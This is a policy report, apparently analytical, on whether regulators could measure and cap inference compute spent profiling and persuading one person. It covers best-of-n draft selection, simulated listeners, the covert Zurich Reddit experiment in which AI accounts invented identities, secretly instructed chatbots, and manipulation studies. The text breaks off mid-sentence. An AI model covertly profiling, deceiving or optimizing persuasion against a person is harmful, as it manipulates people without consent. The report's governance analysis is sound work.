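# Measuring and limiting the inference compute spent modeling one person

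## How AI systems spend computation on one person

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained AI model. Unlike training compute, which the developer spends building the model before release, it accrues every time someone uses the model. The amount depends largely on how much text the model reads and writes, measured in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Since late 2024, many models have also generated reasoning tokens, text they produce while working towards an answer, often hidden from the user. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) explains in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a model working through a problem at length can split it into parts, catch its own mistakes and change approach before replying. On some benchmarks, a model without reasoning would need about ten times the training compute to do as well.

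The amount of computation spent on a request is a choice. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), gives the example of spending 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple, intuitive task. An operator, meaning the firm or person that deploys an AI system and sets its aims, can also spend computation on working out who somebody is, how they would react to a message, and which of many possible messages is most likely to move them. This is person-directed compute, which means inference that makes predictions about an identified person, or that selects outputs by their predicted effect on that person. This report examines whether a regulator could measure and cap it.

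The caller is the account that sends requests to a model and pays for them. The subject is the person whom the computation predicts, simulates or is meant to influence. Sometimes the caller is also the subject, as when a chatbot is meant to keep its paying user subscribed. A donor who receives an AI-written fundraising letter is only a subject, and may never learn that a model was involved.

Model providers already limit how much each account can consume, but not how much of that goes toward any one person. A fundraising firm that writes to 10,000 donors could reach its quota after using very little compute on each, while a firm with the same quota could use all of it on one wealthy prospect, or open a second account to exceed it. A per-person budget would cap the person-directed compute spent on one subject over a stated period, across all accounts. No such rule is known to be in force anywhere.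 Research on governing inference also tends to focus on other parties. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the people who might evade a rule into developers, deployers, end users and those who modify a model. A per-person rule would also have to keep track of the person being modeled, who may be none of these.

### From a profile to a search

The simplest way to spend computation on a person is to infer a profile. A model reads what the person has written and returns guesses about age, politics, worries or tastes, which then go into the instructions for whatever the system writes next. A long history takes more computation to read than a short one, though the operator can store the result and reuse it. The profile need not be demographic. In *MA²P*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a persuasion system in which one component reads the conversation so far and extracts the listener's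 beliefs, desires and unspoken concerns, a second turns those into a specific strategy, and a third writes the message. Their example is a person reluctant to start psychotherapy who mentions money and a busy schedule. The system is meant to bring up insurance cover and online appointments, whereas an ordinary model tends to answer with the general benefits of therapy.

An operator can also have the model write n candidate messages, then score them and send only the best. This is called best-of-n selection. It works because a language model's answers vary somewhat between runs, so a larger batch is more likely to contain an unusually good one. The subject sees a single message of normal length and can't tell from it how many drafts the operator discarded, if any.

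The simplest way to score drafts is to ask a general-purpose language model which of two is more convincing. A more specialized option is a reward model, which is trained to score outputs. To build one for persuasion, an operator would collect past messages along with what happened after each (a purchase, a donation, a changed survey answer) and train the model to predict the outcome from the message, perhaps with the recipient's profile as a further input. The reward model then scores every new draft. The selection is only as good as the scores, and the top-scoring draft in a batch of a thousand may be the one whose persuasiveness the scorer most overestimates.

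Instead of scoring a draft directly, the operator can test it on a simulated listener, a model that receives the subject's profile and replies as the subject. Zhang and colleagues tested their system this way in 525 scenarios. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a person with set beliefs and desires and also judged whether the persuasion had succeeded. When GPT-4o-mini was the persuader too, the system raised the success rate from 45% to 79%, and four other models gained between 20 and 29 percentage points. These figures are weak evidence about people, since the same model played the listener and judged the result. The average conversation also shortened from 2.94 turns to 1.86, but in each turn the system read the listener, chose a strategy and wrote, while the plain model only wrote. A count of visible messages would therefore wrongly suggest that the system was doing less.

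A simulated listener lets a system look several turns ahead. If the system considers four messages at each turn and imagines four replies to each, one exchange gives 16 branches, two give 256 and three give 4,096. The system then picks the opening message whose branches tend to end well. The best-known precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. As Ord describes it, its network predicted good moves and the likely winner, and a search procedure ran that network thousands of times to explore possible continuations. With search, the finished program had an estimated rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength. Without search, the same network rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Lookahead is much harder in conversation. The rules of Go determine the exact position after each move, but a simulated reply is a guess about a person, and a plan four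 replies deep depends on four guesses in a row. Zhang and colleagues use a general definition of planning that includes this kind of lookahead, but their system chooses one strategy per turn and writes one reply.

Finally, an operator can model a person while that person is away. Between sessions, a model can reread stored conversations, revise the profile, test possible openings on the simulated listener and save the best for the next visit. The user doesn't request this, and it may leave no trace in any conversation. Commercial chatbots already have the data for it, since they often draw on earlier exchanges and on inferences about their users, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Remembering that a user is vegetarian is very different from rehearsing a sales pitch overnight on a simulation of them,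 but both involve a stored model of one person and use inference compute that the person did not directly request.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich used profiling, best-of-n selection and automated scoring together on people who did not know they were in a study. The team worked in r/ChangeMyView, a community of almost four million users on the discussion site Reddit, where members post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a symbol called a delta, which gives researchers an unusually clear record of which replies persuaded someone.

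*Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract by an unnamed team, describes the pipeline. Software excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models might lack, and randomly assigned the rest to three conditions balanced by topic and readability. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments, and those guesses went to the models that wrote the replies. The generic and personalized conditions both used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The "community aligned" condition used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

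From there the procedure was the same for everybody. The system drafted 16 replies, and a language model judge ranked them in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes, so that the reply would not appear suspiciously fast.

Each posted comment was chosen from 16 drafts through a knockout of 15 comparisons. In the personalized condition, the system also read up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The team answered 1,061 posts, which took nearly 17,000 drafts. This is still a small search compared with what an operator could run.

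Someone later deleted more than half of those posts, and the team dropped them, which left 478 for analysis.

| Condition | What the models knew about the poster | Drafts per reply | Share of comments earning a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | The post and five inferred attributes | 16 | 0.18 (0.13 to 0.25) |
| Generic | The post | 16 | 0.17 (0.12 to 0.23) |
| Community aligned | The post | 16 | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) |
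| Human baseline | Whatever commenters chose to look up | n/a | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.03) |

The personalized replies did better than 99% of the individual users the team compared them with. The profiling seems to have contributed little to this result, although press coverage understandably focused on it. Generic replies succeeded almost as often, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. The profiles contained only five demographic guesses, so this doesn't prove that richer profiles wouldn't help.

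The search over drafts matters more for a rule about computation, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect. Every AI condition used 16 drafts and a tournament, and no group of posters received a single unselected draft. The lead over human commenters therefore can't be divided between selection and the models' writing ability. The community-aligned replies suggest that selection doesn't guarantee persuasiveness, since they went through the same tournament and earned deltas about half as often as the generic ones.

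The gap between the AI accounts and the humans has other possible explanations too. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed the comments that the community's moderators later released, and found that the account claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43% of them. A model can claim to be a lawyer in one thread and an abuse survivor in the next. Most human commenters presumably do not do this, and it may well be persuasive. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, published in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, criticized the original study for lacking controls for bots, trolls and deleted posts. The deletions seem the most serious problem, because they removed 583 of 1,061 cases, and whether people changed their minds may have affected whether they deleted their posts.

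Even the basic totals are uncertain. Jaidka and Ahmed count 1,532 comments on 1,515 threads in the released archive. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. Neither comment count clearly matches the abstract's 1,061 posts. If outsiders cannot agree on how many comments the accounts published, they are unlikely to be able to reconstruct the drafts that stayed private.

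The case also shows why tracking compute by caller doesn't measure how much is used on one person. The research team was the operator and sent requests through its own accounts, while the subjects were the posters. A quota would have limited the team's total use without showing how much of it went to any one poster. Because the drafts came from models by three developers, a single company searching its own logs might have found only some of the drafts aimed at a given person, all recorded under the researchers' account.

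None of the posters had consented. The community's rules prohibit undisclosed AI content, and the researchers did not approach the moderators until March 17, 2025, after the experiment was over. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. In their public notice of April 26, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators objected that the university's ethics commission had authorized arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalized ones without consulting it again. According to The Decoder, the instructions to the models also contained the false statement that the users had given informed consent and donated their data. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told the Swiss research magazine Horizons that taking part in a study is a service, so researchers owe people information about the risks even when those are low (*The Reddit moderators rightfully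 think of themselves as protectors*, 2025).

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university at first stood by its approval of the project but confirmed that the principal investigator had received a warning. The university told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. After Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, the university said that the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The team withdrew its draft and apologized, and Reddit banned the accounts. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reported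 that the university later said the lead researcher had left before the study began, which in its view made the researchers responsible. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the apparent profiling of users was a concern, but had not opened a formal investigation at that point.

The moderators complained about the lack of consent, the invented identities and the mining of posting histories, but did not mention the sixteen drafts written for each comment.

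### Why regulation counts training compute

Lawmakers who set compute thresholds for AI have based them on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of computer arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An executive order under President Biden, since revoked, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure along with a test of company revenue. Ansari compared the European and American thresholds with the emerging British regime and found that none of them covers inference.

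*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists four properties that made training compute attractive as a stand-in for capability. It is quantifiable. It is detectable, because a frontier training run is hard to hide. It is excludable, because governments can deny someone the chips. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with few firms making those chips. For a long time training compute also tracked what models could do, so regulators could use one number to identify a handful of powerful systems and leave everybody else alone.

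Ord argues that inference scaling weakens the relationship between training compute and capability. The original version of the argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), uses the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference counts for about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. Increasing inference 10,000 times is four tenfold increases, which count for about 2.8 tenfold increases in training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the European threshold, should then perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is over every threshold mentioned above. An actor who cares about only a few tasks could afford multipliers that would be too expensive across a whole customer base. Ord had dangerous technical tasks in mind, but the same economics apply to persuading one important person.

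Ord later revised the essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and softened its main claim. He had originally argued that inference scaling threatened to break governance based on training-compute thresholds, but the revision says that it "complicates" them. The revision stresses that the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of training compute, and that extra inference compute often stops improving results past a certain point. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to take inference compute into account, although the EU's threshold does not address it.

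Ruiloba Portilla tested the claim against benchmark data in August 2026. Reducing training compute by a factor of ten required about 1.4 factors of ten more inference compute, or roughly 25 times as much. (The two token counts given for one science benchmark, 1.6 million and 111,300, imply a ratio closer to 14.) Ruiloba Portilla thinks the results weaken Ord's case somewhat, though the exchange rate itself hardly does so, because 1.4 is almost exactly the reciprocal of Ord's 0.7. The disagreement is over how far inference can keep substituting for training. Returns diminished in every period studied, and models with more training scored higher at any given amount of inference compute, so a small model may plateau long before it has made up a thousandfold difference. But the number of tokens that models can use before they plateau has generally been growing.

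Others have concluded more broadly that rules focused on the trained model are incomplete. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, argues that inference lets smaller models imitate larger ones and that oversight should extend to the systems, companies and cloud services around a model. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, adds that the results of a safety test run at one inference budget may not hold for the same model at a larger one, and recommends keeping logs of reasoning in regulated applications.

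All of this work treats inference as a way to make a model more capable in general, but a per-person budget also has to account for whom the inference is about. In his original essay, Ord considered adding inference to the existing thresholds and saw serious problems, because those thresholds regulate dangerous objects, and a limit that includes inference would depend on how somebody uses the object. A cap on how much inference an operator runs to model one person is already a rule about use.

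A limit on the inference compute spent modeling one person would also lack most of the advantages that made training compute convenient to regulate. Whoever runs the machines can still measure inference, but 16 drafts aimed at one Reddit user look much like 16 drafts of anything else, and producing them doesn't require an unusual data center. Ord notes that inference spreads easily across locations and suppliers, which weakens chip export controls, data center monitoring and rules that require cloud companies to know their customers. Those tools were built to find very large computations and would have missed the Zurich team's entire experiment.

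## Checking whether more computation buys more influence

A per-person budget is worth having only if the computation it limits contributes to influence. The Zurich experiment could not show whether it does, because every AI reply came from the same 16-draft tournament. Other researchers have varied one factor at a time, but rarely the computation that a budget would limit.

Personal data, model size, selection among drafts and length of reasoning may each affect influence, so it helps to consider them separately. Model size affects the compute used for every token, whoever the subject is. After choosing a model and collecting a profile, an operator can still use more compute on one person by generating more drafts or allowing longer reasoning. Evidence on selection and reasoning is therefore most directly relevant to a cap on compute per person.

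### The largest set of experiments

The most useful figures come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). The researchers tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

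| What changed | Extra computation per reply | Change in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data added | Little: a short profile to read | +0.43 |
| Ten times the training compute, same tuning | Usually more per token | +1.83 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | Little, unless replies get longer | +2.29 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | Probably none | +3.50 |
| Best of at least 12 drafts, open models | At least 12 times the writing, plus scoring | +2.32 |
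| Best of at least 12 drafts, developer-tuned models | At least 12 times the writing, plus scoring | +0.63 |

Some of the largest gains needed little or no extra inference. Tuning is further training that shapes how a finished model converses. Two versions of GPT-4o that probably differ only in tuning were 3.50 points apart, while the researchers' curve predicts a gain of 3.19 points from a hundredfold increase in training compute. Size did matter among open models that the team tuned identically. Among commercial models, which each developer tunes in its own way, the estimated gain from a tenfold increase was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

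*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found similar variation among newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for an immigration policy by 22.4 percentage points and Grok 4 by 18.8. The instruction to use facts, which had helped in the British experiments, cut GPT-4.1's average effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. A thousand tokens from one model may therefore have noticeably more influence than a thousand from another, and a token budget would not reflect that difference.

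### Choosing among drafts

The selection experiments come closest to testing whether more inference compute increases influence over people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn of a new conversation, the model scored at least 12 candidate replies by how persuasive they were likely to be. A seven-turn conversation would involve at least 84 drafts, and the participant would see seven of them.

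The comparison group talked to the same models without this search, so the groups differed mostly in person-directed compute that participants couldn't see.

With open models, selection added 2.32 points. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or beating the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, with a weighted average of 0.63 points. One experiment found no benefit (−0.08 points) and the next found a gain of 0.80. The researchers suspect that heavily tuned models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variety to select from.

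This isn't a clean test of whether more computation increases influence, though. The gain depended on a reward model trained beforehand on tens of thousands of conversations with other people, and a per-person compute limit would not include that training. The experiments also didn't properly compare different amounts of computation. The system chose among 12 drafts in one experiment and 20 in the next, but the models differed too.

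A simple calculation suggests what a dose comparison might find. Suppose that the true persuasive effects of a model's drafts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the scorer's ratings, also normally distributed, have a correlation of ρ with those effects. The expected gain from sending the top-scoring draft is then

gain = ρ × σ × m(n),

where m(n) is the average highest value among n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.63 for 12 drafts, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from 12 drafts to 1,000 costs about 83 times as much and only doubles the gain. Doubling the scorer's correlation with the truth would achieve the same with no more drafts.

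If the formula is roughly right, a cap would have to be tight to have much effect. Cutting an operator from 1,000 drafts to 12 would still leave half the benefit of selection. The formula also accounts for the weak results with commercial models, whose drafts may vary less (a smaller σ). At high n, real scorers could do worse than the formula implies because they may pick drafts they have overrated. But Hackenburg and colleagues think their figures understate what selection can do, because their reward model chose among replies written under a single persuasion strategy. Replies written under different strategies would have varied more.

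### Longer messages

Selection also led the open models to make 1.15 more factual claims per conversation on average, and the share of claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. Across all the experiments, conversations with more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models may run out of reliable facts as they make more claims.

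Writing more text for someone also spends more inference on them, and a later experiment tested the effect on persuasion fairly directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters and other human persuaders. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. In one condition, the researchers made it write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds, as the debaters did. This reduced its effect by 4.2 points, enough to erase its lead over debaters who had trained against it. Factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

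This is good evidence that the volume of text matters, but length and speed changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. The evidence also covers only text that people received. A rule on message length could address that text without anyone inspecting the operator's records. A per-person budget is mainly meant to limit the drafts, simulations and reasoning that never appear in the conversation.

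Nearly all of these figures measure opinions and may not carry over to behavior. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. The conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points in the second of two experiments. In the first, however, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing across 15 combinations of model and conversation type (r = 0.05). Instructing the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Extra computation that produces more factual arguments might therefore shift someone's stated view without making them any more likely to act. A reward model trained on opinion surveys might also select the wrong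 messages for a fundraiser.

### Personal data

The 0.43-point gain from personalization in the British experiments is an average over three methods. In one, the model received the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. The other two added nine details, such as age, education, party and trust in AI, and used the personal information to train the persuading model or to help the reward model choose among replies. No method added more than one point.

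In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents the participant's demographic details. When GPT-4 with personal data and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Compared with human opponents, it raised the odds of greater agreement after the debate by 81.2%, with a wide interval from 26.0% to 160.7%. Because both figures compare GPT-4 with humans, they combine the effect of the personal data with any advantage GPT-4 had without it. They are therefore consistent with personalization alone having a small effect.

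A missing comparison group has misled researchers elsewhere. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, describe a project in which an analysis of three political experiments ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot did not personalize, and found no significant difference. Their review also includes an argument that demographics are the wrong data to use, because people may not care much about their own age or education when they form an opinion, and that personality or moral values might work better. At least one earlier project found that messages matched to psychological profiles were more persuasive, so the small average effect for demographic and political data may not apply to every kind of profile.

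Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to decide on a budget for a fictional flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts' recommendation, using the same arguments for everybody. For some participants, it related its explanations to their work, studies or hobbies, and for some it used a warmer tone. Either change alone made the assistant less persuasive, and the plain, neutral version persuaded the most. The tailored assistant said it was explaining things with the person's background in mind, which may have felt forced, and a subtler system might do better. The researchers switched the model's reasoning off throughout, so the experiment did not test whether longer reasoning makes an assistant more persuasive.

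Personalization could also matter more over time than in a single conversation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For one group, a model rewrote a summary of the person's earlier conversations after each day, a modest version of the between-session modeling described earlier. Participants' views of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it was personalized. The personalized groups did differ in how they sought advice and shared information. The study didn't test persuasion, but a system that affects what people disclose may also affect how much an operator can learn about them.

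Storing and rereading a profile takes little computation, so a compute budget would be a poor way to restrict the use of personal data, even if the data were very powerful. Restrictions on collecting or using the data would be more direct.

### Reasoning about the listener

More reasoning might allow a model to work out what someone believes and plan around it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests whether o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, does this. Theory of mind is the ability to understand other people's behavior through their beliefs and desires. In the game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows everything about the proposals, while the listener knows only part, and success can depend on revealing some facts and withholding others. In some games the persuader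 sees what the listener knows and wants, and in others it has to ask.

| Listener | o3, listener's views hidden | o3, views shown | Human persuader, views hidden | Human persuader, views shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strictly rational program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People playing an assigned role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own views | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

With the rational program, which responded only to relevant facts, o3 did no better than chance unless it could see the listener's views. With people, it succeeded about half the time even when their views were hidden, but not because it found out more about them. When people held their own views and o3 could not see those views, it asked an average of 0.6 questions per game about what they knew or valued and disclosed an average of 5.1 facts. People often volunteered information, and they seem to have tolerated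 or even liked being given many facts, an approach that would have failed with the program.

The 94% comes from only 18 games, so the jump from 43% to 94% is weaker evidence for the value of knowing the listener than it seems. The researchers had excluded more than half of the games they collected, mostly because the listener's first choice did not match their survey answers. When the researchers relaxed those exclusions, the gap was no longer significant. The results suggest that knowing someone's views may help a reasoning model considerably, but that it can persuade people without working those views out. An operator could therefore pay for a lot of reasoning during a conversation and influence the person with very little modeling of them.

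The researchers ran o3 on its default settings and did not compare longer and shorter reasoning. Experiments that switch reasoning on and off have measured things other than influence. *PerSo* (2026) tests how well models understand persuasive conversations. In that test, reasoning raised the largest Qwen-3.5 model's score on reading emotions from 41.0% to 48.75%, but lowered a mid-sized version's accuracy on intentions from 73.75% to 66.5%. Extra reasoning does not reliably help a model understand the other person, even when it can read the whole conversation.

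*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion directly, but with AI models as the listeners. When the persuader reasoned privately before writing its message, the results were mixed. On factual questions, success fell by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, and rose by 1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. When the listener could read the reasoning, success rose by 21 points on average. In a follow-up test, showing the reasoning raised success from 46.3% to 65.8%, but meaningless padding of the same length raised it to 62.3%, and repeating the conclusion many times raised it to 70.9%. The AI listeners apparently responded to length as much as to content.

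### Simulated people

That weakness matters for operators who use an AI model to stand in for the subject. If the simulated listener is swayed by padding, a longer search will find messages that work on the simulation but perhaps not on a person. The influence that extra computation adds then depends on how closely the simulation resembles a person.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message in a conversation with an AI. Of the 84 people the researchers grouped by how their opinions changed, 44 barely moved. The other 40 shifted a lot early on and then drifted partway back. A language model given ordinary instructions to play the listener did not reproduce these patterns well. On a 100-point scale of human likeness, it scored 64.7, against 80.0 for real participants.

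The researchers then built a listener around a small network of related beliefs. For a claim such as "social media are making people stupid," the network might include the belief that short videos shorten attention spans. At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into arguments, the program adjusts the probability of each belief they concern, and a language model writes the listener's reply from the updated network. This version scored 81.3, about the same as the real participants. Each reply takes several steps, so this version probably uses more computation than a model that simply answers in character.

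The scores for human likeness came from another model, GPT-5.4, and a simulator that produces convincing transcripts may not predict what real people will do. Still, the choice of simulator affects the result of a search. The ordinary simulated listener moved towards the position of a deliberately naive persuader, while the structured one moved away from it. The rankings of leading AI models as persuaders also differed between the two simulators. An operator could run the same amount of simulation with either one and get different advice about what to say.

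A simulation of one particular person, often called a digital twin, has to meet a stricter standard than behaving like a typical person. To be useful, it would have to predict how its subject's reactions differ from those of other people with similar opinions, which human-likeness scores don't measure. If twins captured only average reactions, an operator could run thousands of simulations for each donor and arrive at much the same letter for all of them, and a single search would work about as well. Better twins would change this, so weak returns from today's simulations wouldn't show that the same amount of computation will be harmless later.

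### Getting the chance to persuade

More computation won't persuade someone who never encounters the message. Velez and colleagues tested how often a chatbot has a chance to persuade people in ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built assistant. For eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified assistant for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The difference in support for a basic income of $1,500 a month was about 1 percentage point with the secret instructions and 21 with the open conversation.

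The main obstacle was that the assistant rarely found an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen a subject that fits naturally into talk about money and work. They also added economic news and suggested conversation topics partway through, but 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject.

However, opportunity is only part of the explanation. The third of users with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Among people who received at least one persuasive conversation because of the covert instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. A passing remark is probably a weak form of persuasion, and the covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words naming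 basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The assistant had no reward model choosing its most persuasive drafts, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of using a lot of computation on each user. The researchers replayed people's earlier conversations to estimate how often the assistant would find an opening, and a determined company might use more computation to do the same and plan when to raise a subject. It would still have to avoid being too obvious, because even with this restrained version, users in the covert group were somewhat more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them and less willing to recommend it.

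A fundraiser already corresponding with a donor and a companion chatbot whose user talks to it every night both have fewer problems of this kind. Repeated access may matter because the effects fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An operator who can return to the same person may therefore gain more from a second conversation than from generating another thousand drafts for the first.

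### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have randomly varied how much hidden computation a system spends on each person while keeping everything else the same. The selection experiments come closest, but they compare only no search with one level of search. Apparently, no one has tested whether a model persuades people more when it reasons longer before each message.

Researchers could use existing tools to test whether more computation makes a model more persuasive. They would use one model, one reward model and one set of instructions, and keep the length and timing of messages constant. They would randomly assign participants to receive the best of 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 drafts, and separately assign a short or long reasoning allowance. Since people don't always act on their opinions, the researchers would need to record a donation or a signature as well as a rating. The experiment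 would probably need tens of thousands of participants. Hackenburg and colleagues had 27,605 people in one experiment and 19,812 in the next, but their estimates for selection with commercial models were −0.08 and +0.80 points, which are too far apart to show how the gain changes with the number of drafts.

It would be risky to assume, without checking, that more of a suspicious input means more influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies about public policy contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's views on policy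 or their willingness to act. The explicit instructions did increase some effects in conversations about finance and health, and results in India often differed from those in the other two countries.

A count of drafts or reasoning tokens may be just as loosely related to influence. If most of the persuasiveness gained by choosing the best draft comes from the first dozen, a cap in the hundreds would add paperwork and do little to limit influence. If persuasiveness instead keeps rising each time the number of drafts doubles, the same cap would constrain the operators with the most to spend on one person.

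## Separating work for the user from work aimed at the user

A regulator has to decide which drafts and reasoning tokens to include before counting them. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to recommend a laptop that can edit photos and costs less than $1,200. The assistant reads 40 reviews, drafts 16 recommendations, scores them and shows the best. The search is work for the user if the scorer rates how well each laptop meets the request, and it is aimed at the user if the scorer estimates how likely this user is to buy after reading each draft. The model, the reviews and the number of tokens could be the same in both cases.

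The definition of person-directed compute doesn't separate work for the user from work aimed at the user, because even a helpful assistant has to predict what someone would like. A budget that counted every such prediction would limit good service as well as sales pressure. It therefore needs an exemption for user-requested compute, meaning inference run to carry out a task the user asked for. To decide what qualifies, a regulator could ask who started the computation, whose goal the scorer rewards, whether the scorer measures the quality of an answer or the subject's reaction to it, and whether the user knew and agreed. Each of these tests works in easy cases but fails in others.

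### Who started the computation

EU privacy law has faced a similar problem with cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's device. A website doesn't need consent for a cookie that is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. *Opinion 04/2012 on Cookie Consent Exemption* (2012), from the EU's privacy advisory body, the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, requires that the user took a positive action to request a particular function and that the function is unavailable without the cookie. When someone logs in to see their bank account, the bank can use a cookie to recognize them from page to page, but can't treat the login as permission to track them for advertising. According to the opinion's conclusions, which Preibusch quoted on a web standards mailing list, necessity depends on the user's point of view, not the provider's.

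Applied to inference, this test would count the compute a fundraiser uses to search for the right letter to a donor, because the donor did not ask for it. It would also count most modeling that happens while a user is away. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, list persistent memory and scheduled actions among the places where commercial interests could enter an AI agent, and neither needs a new request from the user. The test is also fairly easy to check, because requests are timestamped and a signed authorization could show who made the request.

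The laptop search shows the test's weakness, because the user started the computation whichever scorer the operator chose. Asking whether the work was necessary helps, since nobody needs a purchase predictor to find a good laptop, but an auditor can only ask that after finding out what the scorer does. Broad standing requests are also a problem. If someone tells an assistant to "help me with my life," almost anything the operator runs could pass as requested. The test also wrongly counts fraud and safety checks as work aimed at the user, because people rarely request them, though they usually want them.

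### Whose goal the scorer rewards

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once proposed a rule of this kind for brokers and investment advisers. *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) applied to technologies that "optimize for, predict, guide, forecast, or direct" investors' behavior. For example, an adviser that earns a percentage of the money it manages has a reason to encourage clients to move their retirement savings into its accounts. A model trained to increase those fees could learn to do the same without any employee intending it, so the proposal covered unintentional conflicts too. Firms would have had to find where their technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, then eliminate or neutralize the effect. They would also have had to keep records of their compliance, according to the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts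 of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*.

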